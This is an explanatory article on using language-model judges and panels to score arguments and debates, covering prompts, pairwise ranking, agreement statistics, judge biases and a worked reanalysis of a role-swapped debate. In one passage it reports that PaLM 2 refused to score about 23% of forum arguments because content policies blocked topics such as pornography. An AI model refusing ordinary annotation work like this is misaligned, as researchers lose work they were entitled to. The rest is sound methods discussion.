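# Scoring Arguments with a Panel of Language-Model Judges: Agreement, Self-Preference and Role Swaps

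## How a language model scores an argument

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt. A prompt can contain an essay or a debate along with instructions for marking it, so the same kind of program that writes arguments can also grade them. A model used this way is called a judge model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the use of judge models to grade chatbots, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Their reasons for using judge models were that they need far less human labour and that they explain their verdicts. Other researchers have since used judge models on debate speeches, research proposals and comments from online forums.

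Some evaluators use a panel of several judge models, often from different companies, and combine their verdicts on each item into one. They may also have the panel score each debate a second time with the debaters' places exchanged. People disagree about how far to trust the result, and much of the disagreement is about how a single judge works.

### One argument, one score

A commenter on an online debate portal argued that television is not better than books. The whole argument was one run-on sentence, which said that books will stay great whatever technology comes along and that "books has its fixed place in every humans heart". In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) gave this comment and about 300 others to two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

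The researchers' prompt began with an instruction to answer a question about a forum comment. It then gave the issue, the commenter's stance, the comment and the definition of a single criterion, in this case clarity. Clarity was defined as using correct and mostly unambiguous language, avoiding needless complexity and staying on the issue. The prompt ended with the question "How clear is the author's style?" and four permitted answers: 3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low and a question mark for "cannot judge". In one version, the researchers also asked the model for reasons.

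In a hypothetical reply, a judge model might give a comment a 2 and add that the point is easy to follow although two sentences have run together. If the same comment were scored for sufficiency, meaning whether the reasons are enough to support the conclusion, a 1 would be easier to defend, because the writer offers only affection for books and nothing about television.

The score also depends on chance and on the wording of the prompt. Models usually draw each word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt can produce a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues therefore ran every prompt at least three times and treated each run as a separate rater. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, avoided the random draw by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model attached to each. A model with 70% on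 2, 20% on 3 and 10% on 1 would then give 2.1. In the 2024 experiment, asking PaLM 2 to justify its score noticeably shifted its ratings. PaLM 2 returned no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policies blocked arguments on subjects such as pornography.

A model can give its reasons before or after the score. In the standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues, the explanation comes first, followed by a rating from 1 to 10. A model generates text in order, so only reasons written before the score can influence it. Recent judges often return both in a fixed format that another program can read. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which describes an entry to a shared task on debating systems, the judge returned a single reply with an explanation and a decimal score for each of the four categories into which the philosopher Paul Grice grouped his maxims of conversation: quantity,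 quality, manner and relation. In either order, the explanation is generated text, not a log of the computation that produced the score.

### What makes an argument good

Many researchers take their criteria from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which surveys theories from Aristotle onwards and sorts argument quality into three parts.

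Logical quality, or cogency, concerns an argument's premises, which are the reasons given for its conclusion. They should be acceptable (rational to believe), relevant (they bear on the conclusion) and sufficient (together they give enough support to draw it). Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is success in persuading an audience, and it depends on emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting tone, a sensible order and the author's credibility. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps to settle a disagreement. It depends on whether the audience accepts the argument as fair to raise, whether it moves the issue towards a conclusion, and whether it answers foreseeable objections. These 11 criteria, the three main qualities and overall quality make 15 dimensions.

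An argument can do well on one part and badly on another. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss a short argument against the death penalty, which says that everyone, including murderers, has a right to life and that an execution violates that right. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument's logic is good. But a reader still angry about a particular murder may reject the first premise, and then the argument won't persuade them. It also doesn't answer the obvious objection that a murderer forfeits the right, which is a dialectical weakness.

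Trained people disagree in the same way. Three annotators used a scale from 1 to 3 to mark a forum comment that favoured banning plastic water bottles. All three gave it a 3 for the relevance of its premises, but for effectiveness they gave it a 3, a 1 and a 2. Few comments in the collection answered objections. On that dimension, 231 of the 304 comments got the lowest mark and one got the highest.

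Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, object that nobody can judge an isolated argument dialectically, because its dialectical value depends on who the opponent is and what they already accept. They extend the point to supposedly logical tests, such as whether a premise is acceptable. Some people would refuse to grant that whales are mammals, while a zoologist would grant it without argument. If they are right, a prompt that contains only the comment about books leaves out some of the information needed to score it dialectically. A debate supplies more of that information because it includes the opposing case.

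### Scores and comparisons

The judge in the books example gave a pointwise score, a number for one text on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead reads two texts and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used a very short prompt. They gave the model two arguments, asked which was logically (or rhetorically, or dialectically) stronger, and allowed three replies: A, B or Tie. A longer version added sub-questions from the 2017 scheme, such as which argument better anticipates counterarguments. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), an example of current practice with research proposals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each compared every pair of methods in both orders on five criteria, with ties allowed, and gave a brief rationale.

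Comparisons are useful because pointwise scores bunch together. In *Before the Action* (2026), judges rated machine-generated hypotheses from 1 to 5, and between 95% and 98% of the ratings in scientific fields were 4 or higher. Head-to-head comparisons spread the same models much further apart. The two methods also ranked the models somewhat differently, with a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the field (1 means identical orderings and −1 means opposite ones). The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, from 45 pairs for 10 arguments to 4,950 for 100.

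A wider spread does not necessarily carry more information, though. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of answers on a 10-point scale. The average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. The same judges still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions the winner changed across repeats of the same comparison.

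Tripathi and colleagues tested this more directly, using open models from 2024 and general chatbot answers instead of arguments. They wrote pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. Pointwise scoring gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the model, while pairwise scoring produced ties in only 2% to 7%. In a second test, they rewrote the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, which flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of pointwise ones.

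*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that pairwise judging of academic papers agreed with human scores better than pointwise scoring did, but the advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from how they ranked the papers. If debates are similar, pairwise judging offers little benefit to someone who only wants to know which of two debaters did better.

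### From choices to a ranking

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument i a positive strength s_i and sets the chance that it beats argument j at

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose judges compare three arguments, A, B and C, 15 times for each pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce these results exactly, because 4/(4+2) = 10/15, 2/(2+1) = 10/15 and 4/(4+1) = 12/15. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same results.

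To find the strengths, a computer starts by setting each one to 1 and then updates them repeatedly. For each argument, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two current strengths, then adds the results. The argument's new strength is its total wins divided by that sum. A has 22 wins, so its first update is 22/(15/2 + 15/2), or 1.47. B gets 15/15, or 1.00, and C gets 8/15, or 0.53. A second pass gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46, a ratio of about 3.5 to 2.0 to 1, and further passes converge on 4 to 2 to 1. Real choices seldom match a set of strengths exactly, in which case the procedure finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

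In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) scored arguments this way, using the choices of paid online workers. Ocampo and colleagues replaced the workers with language models and fitted the strengths to 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, counting each tie as one win for each argument.

The ranking can't show circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 to 5, then every argument has 15 wins and all three get the same strength. The ranking model then predicts an even chance for every pair, although each pair had a clear winner. Judge models sometimes make circular choices like these, so the raw choices are worth keeping.

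### Two debaters and a judge

In the basic debate format, two models argue and a third decides. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) used this format with open questions such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. The first model argues for one side, and the second attacks that case and presents evidence for the other. The debates ran for four rounds. Each debater saw everything from the earlier rounds, and the second speaker spoke last. The judge, usually GPT-4, then received the full transcript and a list of criteria that included use of evidence, rebuttal, logical consistency, persuasiveness and conciseness. It scored both debaters and named a winner.

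Each pair of models debated every topic twice, swapping roles for the second debate. The researchers did this because one side of a question may be easier to defend, and the judge may lean towards whoever speaks first or last. A model won a topic only if it won both debates. This rule is demanding. Llama-2-70b won 9 of 25 topics against the much smaller Llama-2-7b and lost none, so 16 topics had no winner.

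Their flip changed both the speaking order and the side each model defended. Each change is a kind of role swap, which is any exchange of the debaters' places between two scorings. In an order swap, the judge sees the same two cases with their order or speaking roles exchanged. In a side swap, the models debate again, each defending the opposite answer.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two judges is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It can flatter them badly. Take two judges who each rule on the same 100 debates:

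| | Judge 2 picks first speaker | Judge 2 picks second speaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 picks first speaker** | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| **Judge 1 picks second speaker** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 80 debates. But each of them picks the first speaker 88% of the time, and two judges with that habit would agree often even if neither read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

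κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Both judges would pick the first speaker by chance with probability 0.88 × 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12 × 0.12, so p_e is the sum, 0.789. Kappa is therefore about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If the judges had split their votes evenly, with 40 joint verdicts for each speaker and 10 disagreements in each direction, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

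Kappa's chance term comes from how often each judge uses each score, so a judge's kappa is higher partly when it distributes its scores as the other rater does. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with people on debate speeches and found that a small Llama model had a higher kappa than a larger one but agreed less with people on rank order. They used a weighted kappa, a variant for ordered scales in which small disagreements count less than large ones. Some published kappas are not on the usual scale. Ocampo and colleagues report 0.286 for random guessing, which should score about zero, so their figures can't be compared with kappas from other studies.

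Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect from pooling all the ratings and reassigning them at random. For the table above, these are 0.20 and 0.212, so alpha is about 0.06. Alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, which makes it convenient for panels. It also works for human raters. In the 2017 study, the two annotators who agreed most reached an alpha of 0.51 on overall quality and only 0.26 on emotional appeal. Researchers often use ratings like theirs as the human reference for checking a judge model or a panel.

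None of these coefficients shows that the judges are right, because judges who share a bias will agree with each other. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears, such as first. Side bias is a tendency to favour one answer to the debate question, whoever argues for it. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text it wrote more than the text's quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards text from other models in its family. Length or style bias is a tendency to reward a text for being long, confident or polished when its content is no better.

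## An early example: three judge models, one debate, roles reversed

In *SocraSynth*, Chang (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 debate whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. Three OpenAI models then scored the debate twice, with the debaters' roles reversed for the second scoring. All of these models are long out of date, but Chang published every score, so anyone can redo the sums and see how much the verdict depended on which debater had which role.

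### The debate

SocraSynth is Chang's system for running debates between language models under a human moderator. In this debate, Agent A argued for regulation and Agent B argued against it. Each agent proposed five topics, and together they narrowed the ten to five: ethical standards versus innovation, data privacy versus barriers to entry for small institutions, outside oversight of academia, fair access to resources versus partnerships with companies, and global versus national interests.

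The moderator set how strongly the agents should disagree but contributed no arguments. Chang calls this setting contentiousness, a number in the prompt from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (devil's advocate), and the moderator set it to 0.9. The agents debated for four rounds, with A speaking first in each, and then gave closing statements.

On ethics, A opened by arguing that clear rules let researchers innovate within known limits. B replied that regulators lag behind the technology and often don't understand it. By the fourth round A was proposing "agile regulation", meaning rules that regulators keep updating. B answered that real regulatory bodies are too slow for that, and suggested in its closing statement that academics regulate themselves. Neither side cited any sources in its closing statement.

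### The CRIT procedure

The judges scored the debate with a procedure called CRIT, short for Critical Reading Inquisitive Template. Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, had designed it for a single document, such as an opinion article. It works as follows:

1. The model finds the document's conclusion.
2. It lists the reasons that the document gives for the conclusion.
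3. It looks for the evidence behind each reason. If the evidence is a claim from another source, the model runs the whole procedure on that source. It then rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the reason supports the conclusion (validity) and how far to trust the source (credibility).
4. It comes up with rival reasons, which are objections that the document may have left out, and rates those too.
5. It combines the ratings into one score.

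Chang describes the last step as a weighted sum. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, his formula is

score = (v_1 c_1 + v_2 c_2 + … + v_n c_n) / n

where v is the validity of a reason, c is the credibility of its source, and n counts the reasons and rival reasons together. So every reason counts equally, and a doubtful source drags down the reason that relies on it.

Chang's example is a short article calling for regulation of television advertising aimed at children. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, found three reasons in it. The first, that the adverts blur into the cartoons around them, scored 8 for both validity and credibility. The other two, that children may not realise the products cost money and that the adverts often promote unhealthy food, scored 9 for both. Multiplying each reason's two scores, as fractions of 10, gives 0.64, 0.81 and 0.81, which average 0.75.

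GPT-3 also offered a rival reason, that such regulation is difficult to put into practice, and rated it 6 and 6. Chang dismissed it as too weak and left it out of the average. His own formula includes rival reasons, and counting this one would have cut the score to about 0.66. The formula also gives rival reasons a plus sign, so a strong objection can raise the article's score. If GPT-3 had rated this one 9 and 9, the score would have risen to 0.77. GPT-3 was asked how strongly the rival reason *supports* the conclusion, which may avoid the problem, since a good objection should get a low rating if the model follows the prompt literally. In this example, though, GPT-3 seems to have rated how strong the objection was.

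### From an article to a debate

For the debate, Chang gave the judges a simpler version. Each judge identified the main claim, listed the arguments for it, and scored the validity of each one out of 10. It then scored the opponent's counterarguments the same way, named a winner, and explained its choice. The judges did not score sources separately, and each total is the sum of five validity scores. The other debater now supplied the rival reasons and got the points for them, which removes the plus-sign problem.

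It creates a different problem, because a debate has two conclusions and CRIT looks for one. When Chang presented A's case as the argument and B's as the reply, all three judges took the need for regulation to be the main claim of the whole text and treated B's case as a set of objections to it. GPT-3.5 commented that several of B's points didn't "fully negate" the need for some kind of regulation, and GPT-4 gave a similar reason for its verdict. This meant B was expected to refute A, while A only had to make a reasonable case.

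Chang therefore had the judges score the debate again with B's case as the argument and A's as the reply. He reports no second debate, and A still defended regulation, so this was an order swap rather than a side swap.

### The scores

The three judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model (davinci for short). Chang describes them as a panel with "subtly different knowledge bases (and biases)". These are their scores, with A's always given first:

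| Topic | davinci, A argues | davinci, B argues | GPT-3.5, A argues | GPT-3.5, B argues | GPT-4, A argues | GPT-4, B argues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics or innovation | 8–6 | 7–8 | 8–7 | 7–8 | 8–7 | 8–7 |
| Privacy or entry barriers | 7–5 | 8–9 | 7–6 | 8–7 | 9–6 | 8–6 |
| Oversight | 9–5 | 8–6 | 6–7 | 8–7 | 7–6 | 7–6 |
| Equity or partnerships | 6–8 | 8–7 | 8–6 | 8–7 | 8–7 | 7–7 |
| Global or national | 7–8 | 7–8 | 7–7 | 8–7 | 7–6 | 8–7 |
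| **Total** | **37–32** | **38–38** | **36–33** | **39–36** | **39–32** | **38–33** |

Chang writes that A won in both configurations with all three judges, and that this "bolsters confidence" in CRIT. But his table shows a 38–38 tie under davinci in the second configuration, where B scored higher on three topics and A on two.

Davinci may still have named A as the winner, since each judge gave its verdict in words as well as numbers. Chang published the judges' reasons only for the first configuration, so readers can't check. Even in that configuration, davinci's words and numbers didn't always match. It listed A's 7 on global interests among A's strengths, although it had given B an 8 on the same topic.

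### Separating the debater from the role

With both configurations, we can separate A's advantage from the role effect in each judge's verdict. Suppose that in a given judge's scores, A's case is worth *a* points more than B's, and presenting the main argument is worth *r* points more than replying. A's margin is then *a* + *r* when A presents the main argument and *a* − *r* when B does. The average of the two margins is *a*, and half their difference is *r*.

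| Judge | A's margin, A argues | A's margin, B argues | A's advantage | Role effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

All three judges scored A higher on average, so Chang's overall conclusion still holds after the correction. The role affected davinci's scores exactly as much as the debater did, so its second total was level. GPT-4 scored A clearly higher, and the role made little difference to its scores.

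Using margins cancels out changes in how generous a judge is. The judges gave higher marks overall in the second configuration. A's total from the three judges rose from 112 to 115, even though A had moved to the supposedly weaker role, while B's rose from 97 to 107. Someone who looked only at A's points might conclude that replying is an advantage.

GPT-3.5 has a role effect of 0 only because its changes on individual topics happen to cancel out. On ethics, it went from favouring A by a point to favouring B by a point, and on oversight it did the reverse. Its margins on the equity and global topics each moved by one point, again in opposite directions.

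Three judges and five topics make 15 judge-topic pairs. The winner changed after the swap in five of them: three for davinci (ethics, privacy and equity) and two for GPT-3.5 (ethics and oversight). In two more, GPT-3.5's tie on global interests became a win for A, and GPT-4's win for A on equity became a tie. The other eight verdicts stayed the same.

Two of the five reversals favoured A, even though B had gained the main role. Some of the changes are therefore probably due to chance or to the judges' reactions to particular topics. Small changes in score could reverse many of the results, because 44 of the 60 scores were a 7 or an 8, and the debaters were no more than a point apart in 22 of the 30 topic comparisons.

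The judges also disagreed with each other much more than their five-topic totals suggest. Across both configurations, all three named the same winner in only three of the ten sets of topics they scored. Three judges picking winners by coin toss would all agree a quarter of the time.

### What one debate can't settle

Chang reports one score per judge for each topic and configuration. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether davinci's role effect of 2.5 is consistent or due to chance.

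The reason for A's advantage is also unclear. A defended regulation throughout, so the judges may have preferred A's arguments or simply agreed with A's side. Both debaters were GPT-4, so neither had a better underlying model, though one may still have happened to write a better closing statement. There is some weak evidence that the side mattered. After the debate, the moderator lowered contentiousness to 0.3 and asked the two agents for a joint proposal, and they first recommended an adaptive regulatory framework. GPT-4 as a judge praised the same idea, calling A's position the more balanced one. The evidence is weak because A had already pushed for agile regulation during the debate, which may have influenced the proposal. To separate the two explanations, Chang would have needed a second debate in which A opposed regulation.

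Chang also writes that the judges in SocraSynth are different models from the debaters, but in this experiment GPT-4 both debated and judged. Self-preference can't explain why A beat B, since GPT-4 wrote both cases, but it could have raised both debaters' scores. GPT-4 may also judge arguments by the same standards it used to write them, which would make its verdict less informative than another model's.

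The other two judges weren't independent either, because all three came from OpenAI. Evaluators usually combine different models in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and models from one developer are a poor test of whether they do. When all three agree about one debate, it's hard to know whether to count that as three pieces of evidence or closer to one.

Finally, the experiment did not compare the judges' scores with human ratings. Chang asked the judges to assess whether arguments were reasonable, not whether they were true, because policy questions often have no clear right answer. That is a fair choice for this subject, but it makes human ratings more useful, since there is no answer key. The judges also rated the debate as more informative than an ordinary question-and-answer session, but that finding is also based only on the judge models' ratings.

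### How Chang's method changed

Chang kept CRIT in his later work but changed both the judging and the use of the scores. In Chang (2024), in *EVINCE*, the debaters predict something, such as a patient's disease, and give a probability for each possible answer. CRIT no longer picks a winner. It decides how much each debater's prediction counts:

final prediction = (q_A p_A + q_B p_B) / (q_A + q_B)

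Here p is the probability a debater assigns to an answer, and q is the CRIT score for that debater's arguments. Suppose A gives dengue fever a 60% chance and scores 0.9, while B gives it 30% and scores 0.6. The combined prediction is 48%, a little closer to A's. With this weighting, a mistake by the judge shifts the result instead of reversing it.

Chang revised the paper in September 2026. He withdrew a theorem about the best way to pair debaters and now treats it as a rule of thumb. He also warns against treating agreement between debaters as a sign of success, and the same caution applies to agreement among the three judges in the 2024 experiment.

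The judging changed most in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025). Its judges are meant to come from a different model family than the debaters. They don't know which model wrote an argument and don't see the opponent's text. By default, three judges rate each argument from 0 to 1 on evidence, logic and relevance, and the system averages the results. In one example, an argument about how to distinguish two tropical diseases got 0.90, 0.85 and 1.00, which average to about 0.92.

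In principle, these changes address several weaknesses of the earlier panel, but the rule for choosing judges has a gap. Under the rule, Google's Gemini judges debates between GPT-4o and Claude, and Claude judges debates that involve Gemini. The researchers also ran debates between Claude and Gemini, so if they followed the rule there, Claude judged debates in which it had taken part.

Chang and Chang also tested the judges far more thoroughly. On 150 arguments from medical debates, the judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, which the researchers call tentatively acceptable. When they replaced the main judge with one from another family, the winner changed in two or three of 100 debates, depending on how they treated near-ties. They also reversed the order of the debaters for 50 arguments, and the scores changed by 0.038 on average.

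The last result isn't really comparable to the seven changed verdicts out of 15 in the policy debate, because it is an average change in score rather than a reversal rate. Even a small change can flip a close contest. In the debates where replacing the judge changed the winner, the gap between the debaters was typically only about 0.06. Also, if the judges really couldn't see the opponent's text, the order of the debaters had little chance to influence them. Hiding that text may be a good way to reduce the role effect, but it also prevents a judge from properly assessing how well a debater answered the other side.

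The researchers left a comparison with human experts for future work, so the largest gap in the 2024 experiment remained. They treated CRIT scores as one input among several and recommended occasional human checks when the judges are weaker models.

By 2026 Chang was claiming less for such scores. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording how an AI system reached a conclusion, including its claims, evidence and unanswered objections. The scheme still includes CRIT, but Chang and Chang write that "no objective scalar of reasoning quality exists", meaning that no single number can objectively measure how good a piece of reasoning is. Their scores measure how well a record complies with a stated set of rules. On that view, A's 37 points from davinci would measure how A did under one set of instructions, and a different set could reasonably have produced a different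 winner.

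## The case for a single strong judge

GPT-4 was the only one of Chang's three judges that never reversed its choice of winner on a topic when the debaters' roles changed. The two weaker models reversed theirs five times in total, yet their scores counted as much as GPT-4's. One view is that an evaluator should instead use only the most accurate judge available and correct for its known biases.

### GPT-4 against human voters

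This view draws on a 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. They collected human votes through MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and humanities. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and voted for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in a month.

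On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, as well as pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With those included, the figures are 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The comparison slightly favors GPT-4. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated the best result a judge could get. With ties left out, individual voters matched the majority about 90% of the time, so GPT-4 was roughly five points below that ceiling.

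GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers reordered the answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and the first version of Claude in 24%. The test was hard because the two answers were often nearly equal in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time.

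Consistency also depended on the subject, with GPT-4 consistent on 86% of maths questions but only 36% of humanities questions. This is a concern for judging debates, which are usually about humanities questions and often pit two copies of one model against each other.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues asked for every verdict twice, once in each order, and declared a winner only if both verdicts agreed. They also tried adding three worked examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but hardly changed its agreement with people. Making a judge more consistent therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

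### Getting more out of one judge

The most direct test of this approach is *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt. The judges were five models from four companies. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five models are now old.

Two of the methods change only the prompt. In one, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. In the other, it reasons step by step first. A third method, the order swap, runs the judge with the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. A fourth runs the same model three times, with different amounts of randomness, and takes a majority vote. The "combined budget" method uses the scoring criteria and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, run in both orders. The remaining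 three are a vote among models from different companies, a reference answer for the judge to check against, and a fuller combination.

Soumik tested the judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, 200 from the LLMBar benchmark, and 375 pairs of his own. In LLMBar, one answer follows the user's instructions and the other only appears to. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label or the known right answer.

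| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, order swap | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |

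Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, had the best result on MT-Bench using the combined method. It agreed with people 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549, for about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method reached 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much. The 1.5-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that the cheaper judge did as well as the more expensive one. The 71% figure is better than it sounds, since Zheng and colleagues' human voters agreed with each other on only 63% to 67% of comparisons when ties counted.

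Some of the gain may come from how Soumik scored ties. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, and the judge was marked correct on those pairs only if it also said "tie", so a judge that always picked a winner could score at most 76%. Flash declared a tie on 4% of pairs with the plain prompt and on 16% with the combined method, and some of those extra ties will have matched the human ones. This can't explain Claude's gain, the largest of the five, because the combined method cut Claude's ties from 24% to 12%. Most of Claude's gain seems to come from step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, which alone gave it 7 of its 11.5 points.

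The order swap lowered the accuracy of all five judges on LLMBar, and the drop was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama. One answer in each LLMBar pair is better, so a tie is an error. When a judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, the swap rule replaced its correct verdict with a tie.

The tie rule seems more at fault than the swap. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had a small judge model give a probability for each answer in both orders, then averaged the probabilities across the two orders instead of declaring a tie. The judge's accuracy rose by 1.9 points on LLMBar and by 5.5 points on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with known answers. Averaging looks like the better rule for a debate that must have a winner.

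### Formatting and order

Soumik also measured each bias separately. To measure style bias, he showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a way of adding headings, bullet points and bold type. The style score is the share of pairs on which a judge picked the markdown version minus the share on which it picked the prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Flash 0.72, Claude 0.68, Llama 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Position bias, the share of picks for the first answer minus the share for the second, was at most 0.04 for every judge.

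Markdown could simply be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer chose between the versions on 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise figure, but the gap between them and those four judges is wide.

Prompting removed only part of the bias. Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49, but with the combined method, which agreed best with people, it was 0.73. Soumik recommends putting all texts into the same format before judging, which takes little effort and should work just as well for debate speeches. Length is harder to correct for. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred answers padded with filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and none of the methods fixed this for every judge.

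Soumik concluded that position bias had become negligible from an easy test, in which the two answers in each pair were identical. Zheng and colleagues found that the judges of 2023 also always declared identical answers a tie, but often changed their verdicts when the order of merely similar answers was swapped. In Soumik's MT-Bench results, GPT-4o declared 14 ties when it saw one order, and the swap rule produced 83. Most of the extra ties must be pairs on which its two verdicts conflicted. A judge can be sensitive to order without favoring either position overall, as GPT-3.5 was in Chang's debate.

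The effect of presentation order varies widely between judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the better of two summaries with no ties allowed, and reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports almost no average preference for either position in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 pairs of summaries where order affected Haiku's verdict, it chose whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 cases and whichever was shown first both times in one.

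The strongest judges do far better, at least on questions with right answers. Subramanian measured four set-ups on 350 JudgeBench pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1% | 29.3% |

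An evaluator can also correct a judge after the fact. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated confidence to make it accurate within groups of comparisons, such as those where the longer answer came first or where the judge's own model family wrote one of the answers. The correction reduced the judge's biases and improved its predictions of human choices.

### What extra votes cost

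Each judge added to a panel raises the cost, and scoring each debate in both orders doubles it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports fees and accuracy for 13 judge models that run as paid online services. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $6.09 per 1,000 judgments, Claude Sonnet 5 $5.89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro $5.04. A panel of all three would cost $17.02, nearly three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Debate transcripts are longer than the texts in that test, so the fees would be higher, but the ratio should be similar.

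Whether the money buys any accuracy depends on who the other judges are. Suppose three judges are right with probabilities a, b and c, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

P = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

On JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 93.1% of the time, Sonnet 5 88.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.4%. If their errors were independent, their majority would be right 97% of the time. With GPT-4.1 (71.7%) and the open model GPT-OSS 120B (71.1%) in place of the last two, the majority would be right only 89% of the time, which is worse than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Weaker judges can therefore make a panel worse than its best member even when errors are independent, the assumption most favourable to panels. The case against adding strong judges depends on their errors overlapping.

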